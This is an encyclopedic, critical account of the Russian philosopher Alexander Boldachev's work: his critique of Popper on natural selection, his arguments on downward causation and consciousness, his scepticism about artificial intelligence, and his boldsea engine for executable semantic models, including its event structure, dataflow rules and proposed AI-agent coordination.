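# Alexander Boldachev: Russian philosopher, futurist and designer of semantic modelling systems

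## Who is Alexander Boldachev, and what philosophy did he begin with?

Alexander Boldachev (Александр Болдачев) is a Russian philosopher, futurologist and systems architect. He has written on evolution, time, consciousness and artificial intelligence, and worked on blockchain applications. He now develops boldsea, a software engine that runs processes directly from semantic models. He presented it in *Executable Ontologies* (2025). He shares his name with a harpist and composer born in 1990.

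The terms "technological singularity" and "ontology" come up throughout his work. The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which technical progress becomes so fast that nobody can predict life beyond it. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, credits the idea's recent popularity mainly to Raymond Kurzweil of Google and his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In philosophy, an ontology is a theory of what exists, such as Popper's "Three Worlds Ontology", which is covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. In computing, an ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. The models that boldsea runs are ontologies in the computing sense.

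### Career and books

The fullest short account of Boldachev's career is the biographical note to *Blockchain, black magic and event ontology* (2020), an interview with him in the journal *Philosophical Problems of IT and Cyberspace*. It describes him as a philosopher, a member of the Association of Futurologists of Russia, an architect and analyst of blockchain systems and a regular conference speaker, and lists subjects ranging from biological evolution and logic to electronic government. People usually write such notes about themselves, so these labels are probably his own. The editors of *Studia Humana*, which published his main articles in English, call him a "Russian analytic philosopher, opinion journalist" on their page for *The Downward Causality and the Hard Problem of Consciousness*. Neither note gives his education, his first occupation, how he came to philosophy or the year he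 joined the association.

Two of Boldachev's articles appeared in the 2014 volume of *Studia Humana*, one with a Moscow address and the other with a St Petersburg address. By 2019 he was signing as a member of EGAAS S.A., a company in Luxembourg. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists his *The Hard Terminological Problem of Consciousness*. His profile there shows St Petersburg University but no post or degree. He writes for Russian readers on Habr, a site for programmers, and in Topos, an online journal of philosophy and culture.

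Boldachev wrote two books in Russian before the English articles. St Petersburg University Press published *Новации. Суждения в русле эволюционной парадигмы* (*Novation. Judgments in Line with the Evolutionary Paradigm*) in 2007. He later cited it for his view that selection works on several levels at once, with the higher levels setting the conditions for the lower. Lenand in Moscow released *Темпоральность и философия абсолютного релятивизма* (*Temporality and the Philosophy of Absolute Relativism*) in 2011, and he cites it for the claim that no low-level process, chemical or neural, can run without control from a higher level. The articles restate both theses and are the easiest introduction to his early philosophy.

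That philosophy belongs to universal evolutionism, the view that physical, biological and social change form one evolutionary process. The Russian scholar Nazaretyan writes in *Середина XXI века* ("The middle of the 21st century") that by the early 1980s, results from fields as far apart as cosmology and historical psychology indicated that the universe had moved from uniformity and chaos towards variety and organisation. Classical physics had led people to expect the opposite. Boldachev's contribution concerns what drives such a process, and he worked it out in an argument with Karl Popper.

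### Popper and natural selection

Popper, the philosopher of science, held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could refute it. In his autobiography, he concluded that natural selection is not a testable theory but a "metaphysical research programme", a framework within which testable theories might be developed. In *Natural Selection or Problem Solving* (2014), Boldachev agreed but complained that Popper had never properly argued for this conclusion. Popper had explained only why the principle looks circular, with the fit defined as those that survive, so Boldachev set out to prove the conclusion himself.

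Boldachev argues that a scientific law counts as one because it rules things out. Conservation of energy rules out a perpetual motion machine, so building one would disprove the law. But if researchers study a population's environment and predict that trait A will appear after several generations, and trait B appears instead, they will conclude that they misjudged the environment and that B was the adaptive trait. They will keep the principle of selection, as they would have if C or D had appeared. Boldachev compares this with a physicist who explains why liquids of different density settle in layers by saying that an act of selection put them in that order. The explanation would be true in a sense, but uninformative without the law that makes other arrangements impossible.

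This argument works against the bare principle, but less well against biology as biologists practise it. When trait A fails to appear, that refutes the hypothesis about which pressures act on that population, and field and laboratory studies test hypotheses of this kind. Similarly, Newton's second law predicts no motion until somebody specifies the forces.

Popper later changed his mind, writing in 1978 that natural selection can be formulated in a testable way and that, in this form, it turns out to have exceptions. Boldachev thinks this swaps one question for another, because a theory can fail to cover a phenomenon without forbidding it. But if the theory is that selection explains every evolved trait, it does forbid exceptions, and Popper's later position holds up better than Boldachev allows. Boldachev is also hard to follow on gradualness, which Popper had named as the theory's one prediction.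 He first objects that any search by small variations is gradual, then accepts gradualness as a prediction for the sake of argument and finds that the jumps in the history of life have falsified it. That finding is hard to reconcile with the view that no result could disprove natural selection. A few lines later he also concedes that a jump on the scale of a billion years may look seamless to a living population.

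In the constructive half of the article, Boldachev argues that selection is only a method of search. It needs a source of variation and a criterion for checking the results, and the criterion determines the outcome. He points to engineers who run genetic algorithms, programs that vary candidate solutions at random and keep the better ones. The engineers do not credit the algorithm with creating the answer, because they know that the task and the starting conditions determined it. He concludes that a theory of evolution should describe how criteria of selection replace one another over time and how they form a system.

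Here Popper becomes an ally. He had suggested that organisms face concrete problems, many of which are not problems of survival as such, and that changes in behaviour come first. An animal's preferences decide which skills pay off, and the skills in turn decide which anatomy pays off. Biologists rejected the scheme, according to Boldachev, because it seemed to require separate genes for preferences, skills and anatomy. He repairs it by giving each level its own way of varying and of passing on what it has found:

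| Level of selection | How variation arises and lasts |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Training and imitation carry new habits across several generations |
| Development of the organism | Growth varies within the limits the genome allows, and the mother's body influences the embryo |
| Reproductive cells | Genetic change, by the standard mechanism |

Each level is the environment of the one below it. Development adapts to what the animal now does, and the genes adapt to how the animal now develops, until the habit has a genetic basis. The scheme doesn't require habits to change the genes directly, so it stays Darwinian, as Popper had wanted his own to be.

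In the article, Boldachev also argues that Popper contradicts himself about knowledge. Popper divides reality into physical things, minds, and a "third world" of theories, problems and arguments, which exist objectively whoever happens to think of them. He wanted epistemology, the theory of knowledge, to study this third world. He wrote that this would help explain the minds of scientists, while studying their minds would explain little about the third world. Yet Boldachev objects that Popper's evolutionary epistemology is all about what knowing subjects do. Popper's favourite illustration was that from the amoeba to Einstein is only one step, since both proceed by trial and error, but the amoeba dies of its errors and Einstein criticises his. Boldachev regards this as a remark about method. He thinks Einstein differs because he produces new knowledge that exists outside him, and because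 he rejects bad hypotheses by a standard taken from the third world, which the amoeba cannot do. Boldachev even thinks that Thomas Kuhn, the historian who described science as alternating between normal and revolutionary periods, has a better claim to the word "evolutionary" than Popper.

"Contradiction" seems too strong. Popper did hold that the third world acts back on people, and Boldachev quotes the passage and grants that it comes close to a solution. He also admits that much of his disagreement is about terminology. But he is right on a narrower point: trial and error does not explain why particular problems arise in science when they do, and a history of knowledge would have to.

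### Downward causation and the hard problem

Downward causation is the influence of a higher level of organisation on its parts, such as an organism's influence on its cells. Boldachev's levels of selection already rely on something like it, since behaviour there determines the conditions under which genes succeed. He applied the idea to the mind in *The Downward Causality and the Hard Problem of Consciousness* (2014), which appeared in the next issue of the journal.

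His target is the hard problem of consciousness. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness*, Dubrovsky (2019) describes it as the problem of explaining how subjective reality is connected with processes in the brain. The name comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who asked in 1995 why all the brain's information processing does not go on "in the dark". It seems that a brain could sort signals and steer a body without anyone feeling anything. And if every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, experience would be an epiphenomenon, a by-product with no effects.

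Boldachev opens with a case that appears to support this view. Someone starts converting a video file on a computer, then turns off the screen, the speakers and the printer. The conversion still finishes, so the progress bar on the screen contributed nothing to it. Perhaps experience relates to neurons as the progress bar relates to the processor.

He then asks where the code came from. A programmer wrote it for people who wanted to watch or edit a video, and without that purpose the program would not exist. Boldachev accepts that the processor can move bytes around without a picture, and that nobody has to display every cycle of a sorting routine, but he argues that the whole sequence of operations exists for the sake of something at a higher level. He answers the objection that a computer is not conscious by saying that a person combines the "light" and "dark" levels in a single device,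 whereas a computer's light level is in its programmers and users.

Chalmers also asks why the brain's functions are "accompanied" by experience. Boldachev applies the same verb to other cases, asking why mitosis, the division of a cell's nucleus, accompanies certain chemical reactions, and why pursuit accompanies the running of a cheetah. He thinks these questions sound absurd because they assume that the lower process could go on by itself. Mitosis involves many simultaneous reactions, none of which is itself mitosis, and the life of the cell unites them. Similarly, the hunt governs all the contractions in the cheetah's hind leg, so one contraction does not bring about the next. Boldachev asks why people who accept this for muscle cells suppose that neurons drive each other like the gears of a clock.

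He adds that anyone who calls the mind a by-product of closed physical processes should, by the same logic, call life a by-product of closed chemistry. He concludes that the mind poses no special hard problem, because the same problem of how upward and downward causation fit together arises between life and chemistry as between mind and neurons.

It is unclear how much of this answers Chalmers. The programmer's purpose explains why the code exists but plays no part in running it. Once the code is on the machine, the conversion happens whether or not anyone is watching. Someone who regards experience as a by-product can say the same about brains, with natural selection in place of the programmer. Selection would explain why there are brains that process information well, without itself needing to feel anything.

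The biological cases have a different weakness. A complete description of the reactions in a dividing cell, with the place and time of each, is already a description of mitosis, so nobody is left wondering why the cell also divides. Chalmers claims that a complete description of the brain's functions still leaves open why they feel like anything. The parallel therefore assumes the point in dispute. Boldachev even helps Chalmers's case by allowing that the lower-level description would be enough for the reactions of a "zombie-machine", since the zombie, a being that behaves like a person but experiences nothing, is the case that makes Chalmers's question vivid. He gives no biochemical evidence for his boldest factual claim, that no reaction in mitosis determines the next. The article has three references, two to Chalmers and one to Boldachev's own 2011 book.

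I still think the argument has some substance, and its demand for consistency is fair. A philosopher who believes that a cheetah's aim really moves its legs needs to explain why a person's thought would not move neurons.

### Consciousness as a space

Five years later, Boldachev (2019) returned to the subject in *The Hard Terminological Problem of Consciousness*, this time examining its vocabulary. He thinks that writers on the mind switch between two senses of the word "consciousness". The broad sense covers reason and reflection, and the narrow one covers the "picture" that appears when a person wakes and disappears in a faint. He uses only the narrow sense and defines consciousness as the space in which a subject distinguishes objects, which include stones, emotions and the concepts of quantum physics. People call objects external when they find them in three-dimensional space, and internal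 when the objects, like feelings and thoughts, only follow one another in time. He treats consciousness itself not as another object but as the form of the relation between the subject and all these objects.

Boldachev applies his definition to seven questions about mind and body that the Russian philosopher Vadim Vasilyev had drawn up. From the definition alone, he concludes that consciousness is not physical, because physical things are among the objects inside it. The brain does not generate consciousness, although it does generate objects in it. Consciousness cannot affect behaviour, or itself, because only an object can influence an object. The one question left is Chalmers's, which is why the working of the brain involves consciousness at all. Boldachev's formal answer is that a subject is only a subject in a world of objects, and the objects need a space to appear in, but he admits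 that this only sharpens the problem.

These claims are hard to reconcile with the earlier article. In 2014 Boldachev wrote that consciousness caused interactions between neurons and that there was no special hard problem. By 2019 he held that consciousness causes nothing and that the hard problem is the only one of the seven that remains. The disagreement about causation is mostly verbal. He still holds that thoughts, will and the psyche act on the body, but he now counts them as objects in consciousness, so he keeps downward causation and describes it in stricter terms. His position on the hard problem did change, but he does not discuss the change or include the earlier article in his references.

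He also offers a view of what the picture is for. He prefers an "active" model of behaviour, for which he cites the physiologist Pyotr Anokhin, to the "reactive" model he traces to Descartes, in which a stimulus produces a response and awareness adds nothing. In the active model, people respond to what is in the picture, whether or not a signal from outside put it there. They duck a hallucinated rock just as they duck a real one. They also miss much of what does reach their senses. In experiments by the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, most viewers of a ball game failed to notice a gorilla walking through the players. The picture also contains the idea of the result a person is acting to achieve, which no incoming signal could supply.

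Boldachev acknowledges that some of his evidence points the other way. People told under hypnosis not to see an object still walk around it, and sleepwalkers cross narrow ledges that they could not cross awake. He concludes that the psyche can work without awareness, but only from moment to moment. He thinks a person in this state cannot build on what he has just done, pursue a purpose for long, or act together with others, because joint action requires people to pick out the same objects, which they learn to do through upbringing and education. Psychologists could test this claim by looking for planned, many-step behaviour in people who are unaware of what they are doing. But it does not answer Chalmers's question. Hallucinating a rock has causes in the brain, just as seeing one does, and a brain might in principle store memories and anticipate results without any conscious experience.

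Other philosophers do not seem to have discussed the argument in the journal itself. *Studia Humana* has a space for commentary on each article, but there is none on the article on downward causality or on *Natural Selection or Problem Solving. Critical Re-evaluation of Karl Popper's Evolutionism*.

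## What does Boldachev argue about artificial intelligence and the singularity?

In a journal article on the philosophical foundations of artificial intelligence, Boldachev argues that intelligence is exclusively a natural way of solving tasks. He doubts that a universal thinking device makes sense alongside many specialised ones, and he is sceptical of learning and simulated evolution as methods of building AI. He also thinks it inadvisable to replace people with AI devices without reorganising the field they work in. The biographical note to *Blockchain, black magic and event ontology* listed AI among the topics he had published on by 2020, so at least some of his writing about it predates today's general models.

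None of Boldachev's own texts on the singularity was available for this account, which therefore leaves out his definition, dates and forecasts.

### Can intelligence be artificial?

Boldachev compares artificial intelligence with "artificial life". In *Искусственная жизнь* ("Artificial Life"), the philosopher Margaret Boden (2023) distinguishes two aims that this phrase covers. Some researchers build artefacts to study life, including life as it could be, while others want to create new living things. A simulated ant colony can help researchers study life without being alive, but an attempt to create life fails if the product is not alive. The everyday meaning of "artificial" varies in the same way, since artificial light is real light but an artificial flower is not a real flower. The comparison alone therefore cannot show that artificial intelligence would fall short of real intelligence.

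It may even work against him. Boden asks whether life needs a material body, and whether the living differs from the non-living only in degree. If intelligence is also a matter of degree, a machine could have some of it without having all that people have. Galkin (2012), in *Границы живого* ("The Boundaries of the Living"), argues that the boundaries of biological life are open and mobile, and that the field of artificial life rests on this. Someone who accepts this about life has little reason to treat "natural" as a fixed part of the meaning of "intelligence".

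Boldachev also criticises the common definitions of AI, and they do have faults. One defines it as the capacity of a technical system to perform creative functions that people traditionally regard as their own, so a program could stop being intelligent merely because people got used to it. John McCarthy, who named the field, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. This avoids that problem but is so broad that a thermostat might qualify. Still, bad definitions are weak evidence that there is nothing to define, since biologists have never agreed on a definition of life either.

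Boldachev's own definition can be read in two ways. If "natural" just means "not manufactured", no machine is intelligent, whatever it does. That is a choice about how to use a word, and it doesn't limit what machines can do. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra compared asking whether machines can think to asking whether submarines can swim.

The definition is more interesting if people naturally have something that manufactured machines lack. In his 2014 article on consciousness, Boldachev attributes a computer's purposes to its programmers and users, so the difference might be that people have purposes of their own. On that view, a machine solves a task only as a calculator solves an equation, for somebody who wants the answer. But people did not choose all their purposes either, since many came from evolution and upbringing. To exclude machines on this ground, Boldachev would need to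 explain why a purpose that came from evolution can be a person's own if one that came from an engineer cannot be a machine's own.

### One universal device or many specialised ones?

There is a good case for specialised devices. A chess program is cheaper to run and easier to test than a general system that also plays chess. But similar reasoning would have counted against the general-purpose computer, which displaced many single-purpose machines because writing a new program usually costs less than building a new machine. Most work also mixes several kinds of task. To repair software, a programmer has to understand a complaint, guess at the cause, change the code and check the result. If each step had its own device, somebody would still have to divide up the work and carry the results from one device to the next.

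General models now do a good deal of such work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 METR found that the time horizon of the leading models had been doubling about every seven months and had reached about an hour, on tasks that mostly involved software. Later models have had much longer horizons.

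These results make it hard to maintain that a general device has no sensible place beside specialised ones, but they don't show that it is the best choice for every task. METR's measure doesn't compare costs with those of specialised software, and a 50% success rate is too low where mistakes have serious consequences. General models can also use specialised programs, so engineers don't have to choose between the two.

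### Learning and evolution as methods

The same results count more directly against Boldachev's doubt about learning, because developers produced these models by training them. His doubt about evolutionary methods has held up better, and it fits his earlier view of selection as a search whose outcome depends on the criterion. Karpov (2012) reached a similar conclusion in an AI journal article, *Методологические проблемы эволюционных вычислений* ("Methodological Problems of Evolutionary Computation"). He thought that evolutionary AI based on the ideas of the time would hardly get beyond search optimisation, which means looking for the best solution among many candidates. He did not regard this as final and proposed a set of questions whose answers could make evolutionary computation a main line of development for intelligent systems.

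Developers of today's general models mostly use a different method, gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its error. Boldachev's point about criteria applies here too, since people decide what counts as an error. But they may not know in advance what a search guided by even a simple criterion will find. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, and in learning to do so it also acquires some ability to translate, summarise and write programs. This weakens any argument that the results must be limited because the method is simple.

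### When does it make sense to replace people?

Boldachev's claim about reorganisation has a well-known parallel in the history of electricity. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that American factories gained relatively little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors while keeping the old shafts and belts. The larger gains came after owners gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory around them.

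Language models fit into existing work more easily than electric motors did, because they read and write the same documents, code and messages as the staff. A company can give a model a programming task without redesigning the department. A whole job is harder to hand over, because an employee also notices what needs doing, finds out what a client really wants and takes responsibility for the result. A test built from set tasks with checkable answers leaves out much of this. Boldachev's claim is therefore more convincing about replacing people, which was his subject, than about automating particular tasks.

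He has since made a similar complaint about blockchain, which he had worked on himself. ForkLog's *Alexander Boldachev*, a summary of a podcast in which he appeared as the founder of boldsea, reports his view that blockchain cannot scale to real tasks such as supply chains and voting. He cited the failure of projects from 2017–2019 and said the industry had turned into a "token exchange" instead of becoming part of the real economy. He expects automation systems to replace blockchain, with code, AI and cryptography as tools in them, "not dogmas". This doesn't amount to a change of mind about intelligence, since he can call a program a useful tool and still deny that it is intelligent.

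## How did his idea of events become a modelling language and software?

Boldachev traces boldsea to "Subject-event approach to modeling complex systems", an article he published on Habr in 2015. The approach describes any activity as a set of events, each recorded by an identified subject. An event here is the act of noticing and recording a change, so an unnoticed change is not an event. This resembles his later account of consciousness as a space in which a subject distinguishes objects. In the software, the subject becomes an "actor", which can be a person, a sensor or a program.

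Boldachev also worked on blockchains, which are records that many computers keep in identical copies, adding new entries in linked batches called blocks. By the time of *Blockchain, black magic and event ontology*, his subjects included trust technologies, web 3.0 and the semantic modelling of complex systems. A year later he published "Architecture based on event semantics" in the Russian journal *Open Systems*. In *Executable Ontologies*, Boldachev cites that article for the idea behind boldsea, that one graph of causally linked events can describe both the state of things and how they change.

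He later judged blockchain obsolete. In the podcast that ForkLog summarised, he said that it was relevant when the internet was slow, but that modern networks can reach agreement on each transaction separately. He also complained of a "fetishization of decentralization", since many processes involve only a small cluster of participants, who can ignore everyone else's transactions. But slow connections were never the only reason for blocks. In Bitcoin, the computation required to produce each block also lets strangers who don't trust each other agree on which transactions count, which a faster network alone wouldn't do.

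### What an event contains

Every event in boldsea has the same six parts. The example in the table is Boldachev's sample record of an offer to sell a turbine.

| Part | What it holds | In the turbine example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A hash, which is a code computed from the event | A string of 40 characters |
| Base, type and value | What the event is about, which property it records, and the property's value | An earlier event; "Offer"; the text of the offer |
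| Actor | Who or what recorded the event | The code of whoever made the offer |
| Cause | Links to the events that had to come first | The same earlier event as in the base |
| Model | The template that allowed the event | The model for processing requests |
| Timestamp | Date and time | 23 October 2024, 10:59 |

The base can be any earlier event, including one that records a property. This lets an actor record that a temperature is 38 and then, as a property of that reading, that the temperature is rising. Boldachev allows up to five levels of nesting. Every event must name its actor, so if two sensors disagree, both readings stay in the graph with their sources.

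Like a blockchain, boldsea stores in each event the hash of at least one earlier event, so anyone who alters an old record has to rewrite all the records that depend on it. This protects the graph only if someone else holds a copy to compare, because a company that runs the engine alone could recompute every hash. Unlike a blockchain, the graph doesn't put all events in a single sequence, so unrelated events can happen in parallel.

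The templates are events too. A "model event" might specify that a person has an age between 0 and 120 and that only a manager may enter it. A "reification event" is an entry under that template, such as Smith's age of 35. The engine rejects any entry that doesn't fit its template.

### How a model runs

Business software commonly follows a flowchart, often drawn in a standard notation called BPMN, in which each step leads to the next. Boldachev instead uses dataflow, in which operations can run as soon as their inputs arrive. He takes the idea from the computer scientist Jack Dennis, who described it in 1974. A designer working in boldsea Semantic Language (BSL) therefore attaches rules to each model event rather than writing a sequence of steps.

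A rule called Condition determines when an event can occur. A lending model might require verified documents and a credit score above 600. If the condition is false, the engine subscribes to the relevant data and checks again when they change. Permission determines who may record the event. SetValue gives the engine a formula for filling in a value automatically, and SetDo makes it create or edit other records.

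Boldachev shows how these rules work together by converting a flowchart for handling a product request:

1. The customer chooses a product. Permission limits this to customers, and Condition allows it only until an offer exists.
2. An employee writes an offer once there is a product. The employee can edit it until the manager decides, and again if the manager sends it back.
3. The manager accepts, rejects or returns the offer. The decision is nested under the offer, so it cannot exist without one.
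4. The customer confirms or declines, but only if the manager has accepted.
5. SetValue works out the status. It becomes "process" if the customer confirms, and "closed" if the customer declines or the manager rejects.

In one of his three sample cases, an employee offers a standard configuration for 50,000 rubles with delivery in 14 days. The manager accepts, the customer confirms, and the status changes to "process" without anyone entering it. In the other two, the request closes because the manager rejects the offer or the customer refuses it.

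The conditions alone determine the order of work, so a designer can add a credit check by extending one of them while the process is running. But a missing condition is easy to overlook. The printed model has no condition on the manager's decision, so a manager could apparently change "accept" to "reject" after the customer had confirmed. The status would remain "process", because its formula checks the customer's confirmation first. In a flowchart, the process would already have moved past the manager's decision.

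### Order without a clock

The clocks of computers in a network are never exactly synchronised, so timestamps don't reliably show which of two events came first. *Subject-Event Ontology Without Global Time* (Boldachev, 2025) defines the order of events without them. Each event carries a set of references, *refs*, to earlier events. One event precedes another if a chain of references leads from the second back to the first. If no chain connects them, neither comes first. Boldachev writes this as *hb* = *tc*(*refs*), which means that the "happens-before" relation is the transitive closure of the references, made up of the direct links and all the indirect links they form. An event can refer only to events already in the history, which rules out loops.

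His running example is a fence. Before an actor can record "the fence is red", a model must include the concept of a fence, the property of colour and the permitted values, say red, blue and green. Adding a model for inspection reports lets actors record inspections that previously went unrecorded. Boldachev regards models as the conceptual tools of the people who use them, not as descriptions of an independent world.

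Suppose the colour model lets painters record colours only after an inspection. When a painter records the fence as red, that event refers to the inspection and to the event that created the fence's record. Under what Boldachev calls the "presumption of truth", the rules can use a recorded statement straight away, without the system checking whether it is true.

If the painter then finds that the fence is green, the red event stays visible in the history and the painter adds a green one. The engine links the green event to the painter's previous colour event for that fence, so green comes after red and becomes the painter's current value. But a correction doesn't undo what the engine has already done. If the engine ordered red paint because of the first event, it needs another event to cancel the order.

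A correction by someone else is harder to handle because the automatic link joins only events by the same actor. If the owner records that the fence is green, the graph may contain both that record and the painter's record that it is red. Boldachev wants the graph to preserve such disagreements and leaves each application to settle them. The application can wait for someone to resolve the conflict, pass it to a manager, or choose by a fixed criterion, which may be a timestamp, although clocks play no part in the basic order.

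The formal rules also have a gap. Boldachev defines a test called ExistsMax to find an actor's latest event, and uses it to archive a task once its owner has closed it. But the definition selects the latest event only from those that match the description, so a task that its owner closed and then reopened would still pass the test for "closed". The test should find the latest event first and then check its value.

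A similar problem affects his account of how the engine runs. In each round, the engine adds the events triggered by the current history, and it stops when there are none left to add. In his example, a payment of 950 triggers a check of the client's limit, and the result triggers the payment's execution. He sketches a proof that the rounds always end. However, the payment remains in the history, so it would trigger the check again in the next round unless each rule fires only once, and his definition of a round doesn't require that. An engine can easily include this restriction, but the proof needs it too.

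### How different is it from earlier methods?

RDF and OWL are the standard languages for publishing knowledge on the web in a form that computers can process. RDF stores facts as three-part statements, such as "fence 42 – has colour – red", and OWL adds classes and logical constraints. Boldachev objects that both languages describe a static world and don't record who asserts a fact. He overstates the second point, since the web's standards body has published a vocabulary, PROV-O, for recording who produced a piece of data and how. Boldsea differs in requiring every event to have an actor. It also executes the model itself, whereas rule languages for RDF and OWL depend on a separate engine.

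Boldachev's approach is closer to event sourcing, a common software pattern. Programs that use it never overwrite their data but store every change in a log, and rebuild the current state by replaying the log. Events are ordered by their position in the log, and usually only one program may write to each part of it. Boldachev replaces the log with a graph that many actors can extend. He also puts the reactions to events into the model, rather than leaving them to ordinary program code as event sourcing does.

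The idea of order without clocks comes from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who defined "happens-before" in 1978. For Lamport, one event precedes another if both occurred in the same process and the first came earlier, if the first was the sending of a message and the second was its receipt, or if a chain of such steps connects them. This definition covers every route by which one event could have influenced another. Boldachev counts only the references in the graph, so two records by the same person about different things may have no order. The result is easier to read, but it leaves out influences that the designer didn't anticipate. For example, if a clerk reads one file before filling in another, the graph records no link between them unless the model requires one.

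Boldachev calls his links causes. He criticises time-based ontologies for making it easy to mistake sequence for causation, but his own automatic link has much the same problem. The engine connects green to red only because the same painter recorded one after the other, even though the first record did not cause the second.

### How far has it been tested?

In September 2025, according to Boldachev, the engine was a beta version written in TypeScript, a programming language for web applications. It could run in a browser, and it held its data in memory and could export them to a file. He had tried it on executable contracts, the conversion of BPMN diagrams and distributed voting. He writes in the introduction that the engine was undergoing stress tests, but in the appendix that nobody had yet run load tests. He reports no performance problems in the trials.

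The paper also claims measurable gains in flexibility and speed of development, with the time to create a business process falling from weeks to days, but it contains no measurements of either. The product request shows that BSL can express a short approval process, but not that an analyst would finish sooner with BSL than with existing tools. The voting trials did not include load tests, so they do not show that boldsea can scale where Boldachev thinks blockchain failed.

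Boldachev acknowledges several limitations. Analysts and developers have to learn an unfamiliar way of thinking, and searches of large graphs need more research. He considers the approach a poor fit for high-frequency transactions and for simple programs that only store and edit records. The approach also lacks debuggers, shared vocabularies and libraries of ready-made models. The October paper adds that independent computers without a coordinator still need some way to agree when their records conflict. It suggests several existing techniques, but this problem, which blockchains solve for participants who don't know one another, remains open in boldsea.

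### Robots, games and AI agents

Two further papers applied boldsea to tasks outside office work. In *Behavior Trees vs Executable Ontologies*, Boldachev (2025) compared it with behaviour trees, a standard way of controlling robots. A behaviour tree is a hierarchy of checks and actions that a program runs through many times a second, with the most urgent first. The comparison used a task from an earlier study by Iovino and colleagues, in which a robot delivers an object, interrupts the job to recharge when its battery runs low, and finally returns to its dock. In boldsea, a change in the battery level switches the robot from the delivery model to a recharging model, so the program doesn't have to keep checking the battery.

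The robot was simulated, and values entered in the program replaced sensor reports that it had arrived or picked something up. Boldachev concludes that the two methods need a similar number of elements, but his count for the behaviour tree is inconsistent. He gives 14 nodes for the delivery task in the text and about seven to nine in a table. He sees boldsea's real advantage as having its logic visible in the model, while a behaviour tree hides much of it in the code behind each node.

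In *Executable Ontologies in Game Development* (January 2026), Boldachev models a game character who has to stay warm and fed in winter. Hunting is possible only when the survivor is warm, so cold should take priority over hunger without any command to interrupt the hunt. Boldachev argues that a designer who describes the world correctly doesn't need to program behaviour, because it follows from the conditions.

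The example shows how hard it can be to get the conditions right. Boldachev requires all feeding to stop when the survivor is cold, but his rules for cooking and eating don't mention warmth. In the demonstration, the user lowers the warmth setting after the survivor kills a deer. Boldachev says this makes hunting unavailable, but it already was, because a survivor who has raw meat cannot hunt. A warm, hungry survivor with raw meat and no fire is also stuck, because the rules allow only a cold survivor to gather wood or light a fire. The demonstration can continue only because the user makes the survivor cold.

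These mistakes are easy to correct, but they matter for Boldachev's plans for AI. He wants language models to write BSL from ordinary descriptions, such as a rule that a lone wolf flees from people while a pack of three attacks. The engine would check the result and return any errors for correction. At present it checks for references to missing properties and for events that nothing can bring about. The model of the stranded survivor would pass, since it does contain a way to light a fire. These checks can show that a model is well formed, but someone still has to find out whether it does what the designer wanted.

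Boldachev's larger plan is for AI agents to coordinate and exchange data through the event graph. In his design, executable models define the agents and the dataflow engine activates them. The graph would also serve as long-term memory for language models, which could write models for new agents as needed. Its record of actors and causes would help people trace what an agent had done. However, under the presumption of truth, other agents could act on a false record before anyone corrected it, so permissions and conditions would have to limit the damage.

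By September 2025 the engine had a basic connection to language models, which could draft BSL and turn unstructured documents into models. In January 2026 Boldachev still described the work on language models in games as small-scale experiments. boldsea itself consisted of prototypes, had a small community and lacked plugins for the major game engines, Unity and Unreal. He had not systematically tested its performance under realistic game loads, and he named no organisation that used it. Others also use the phrase "executable ontologies", including Shep Bryan in a 2024 article on language models that Boldachev cites, so the phrase is not evidence that boldsea is used more widely.
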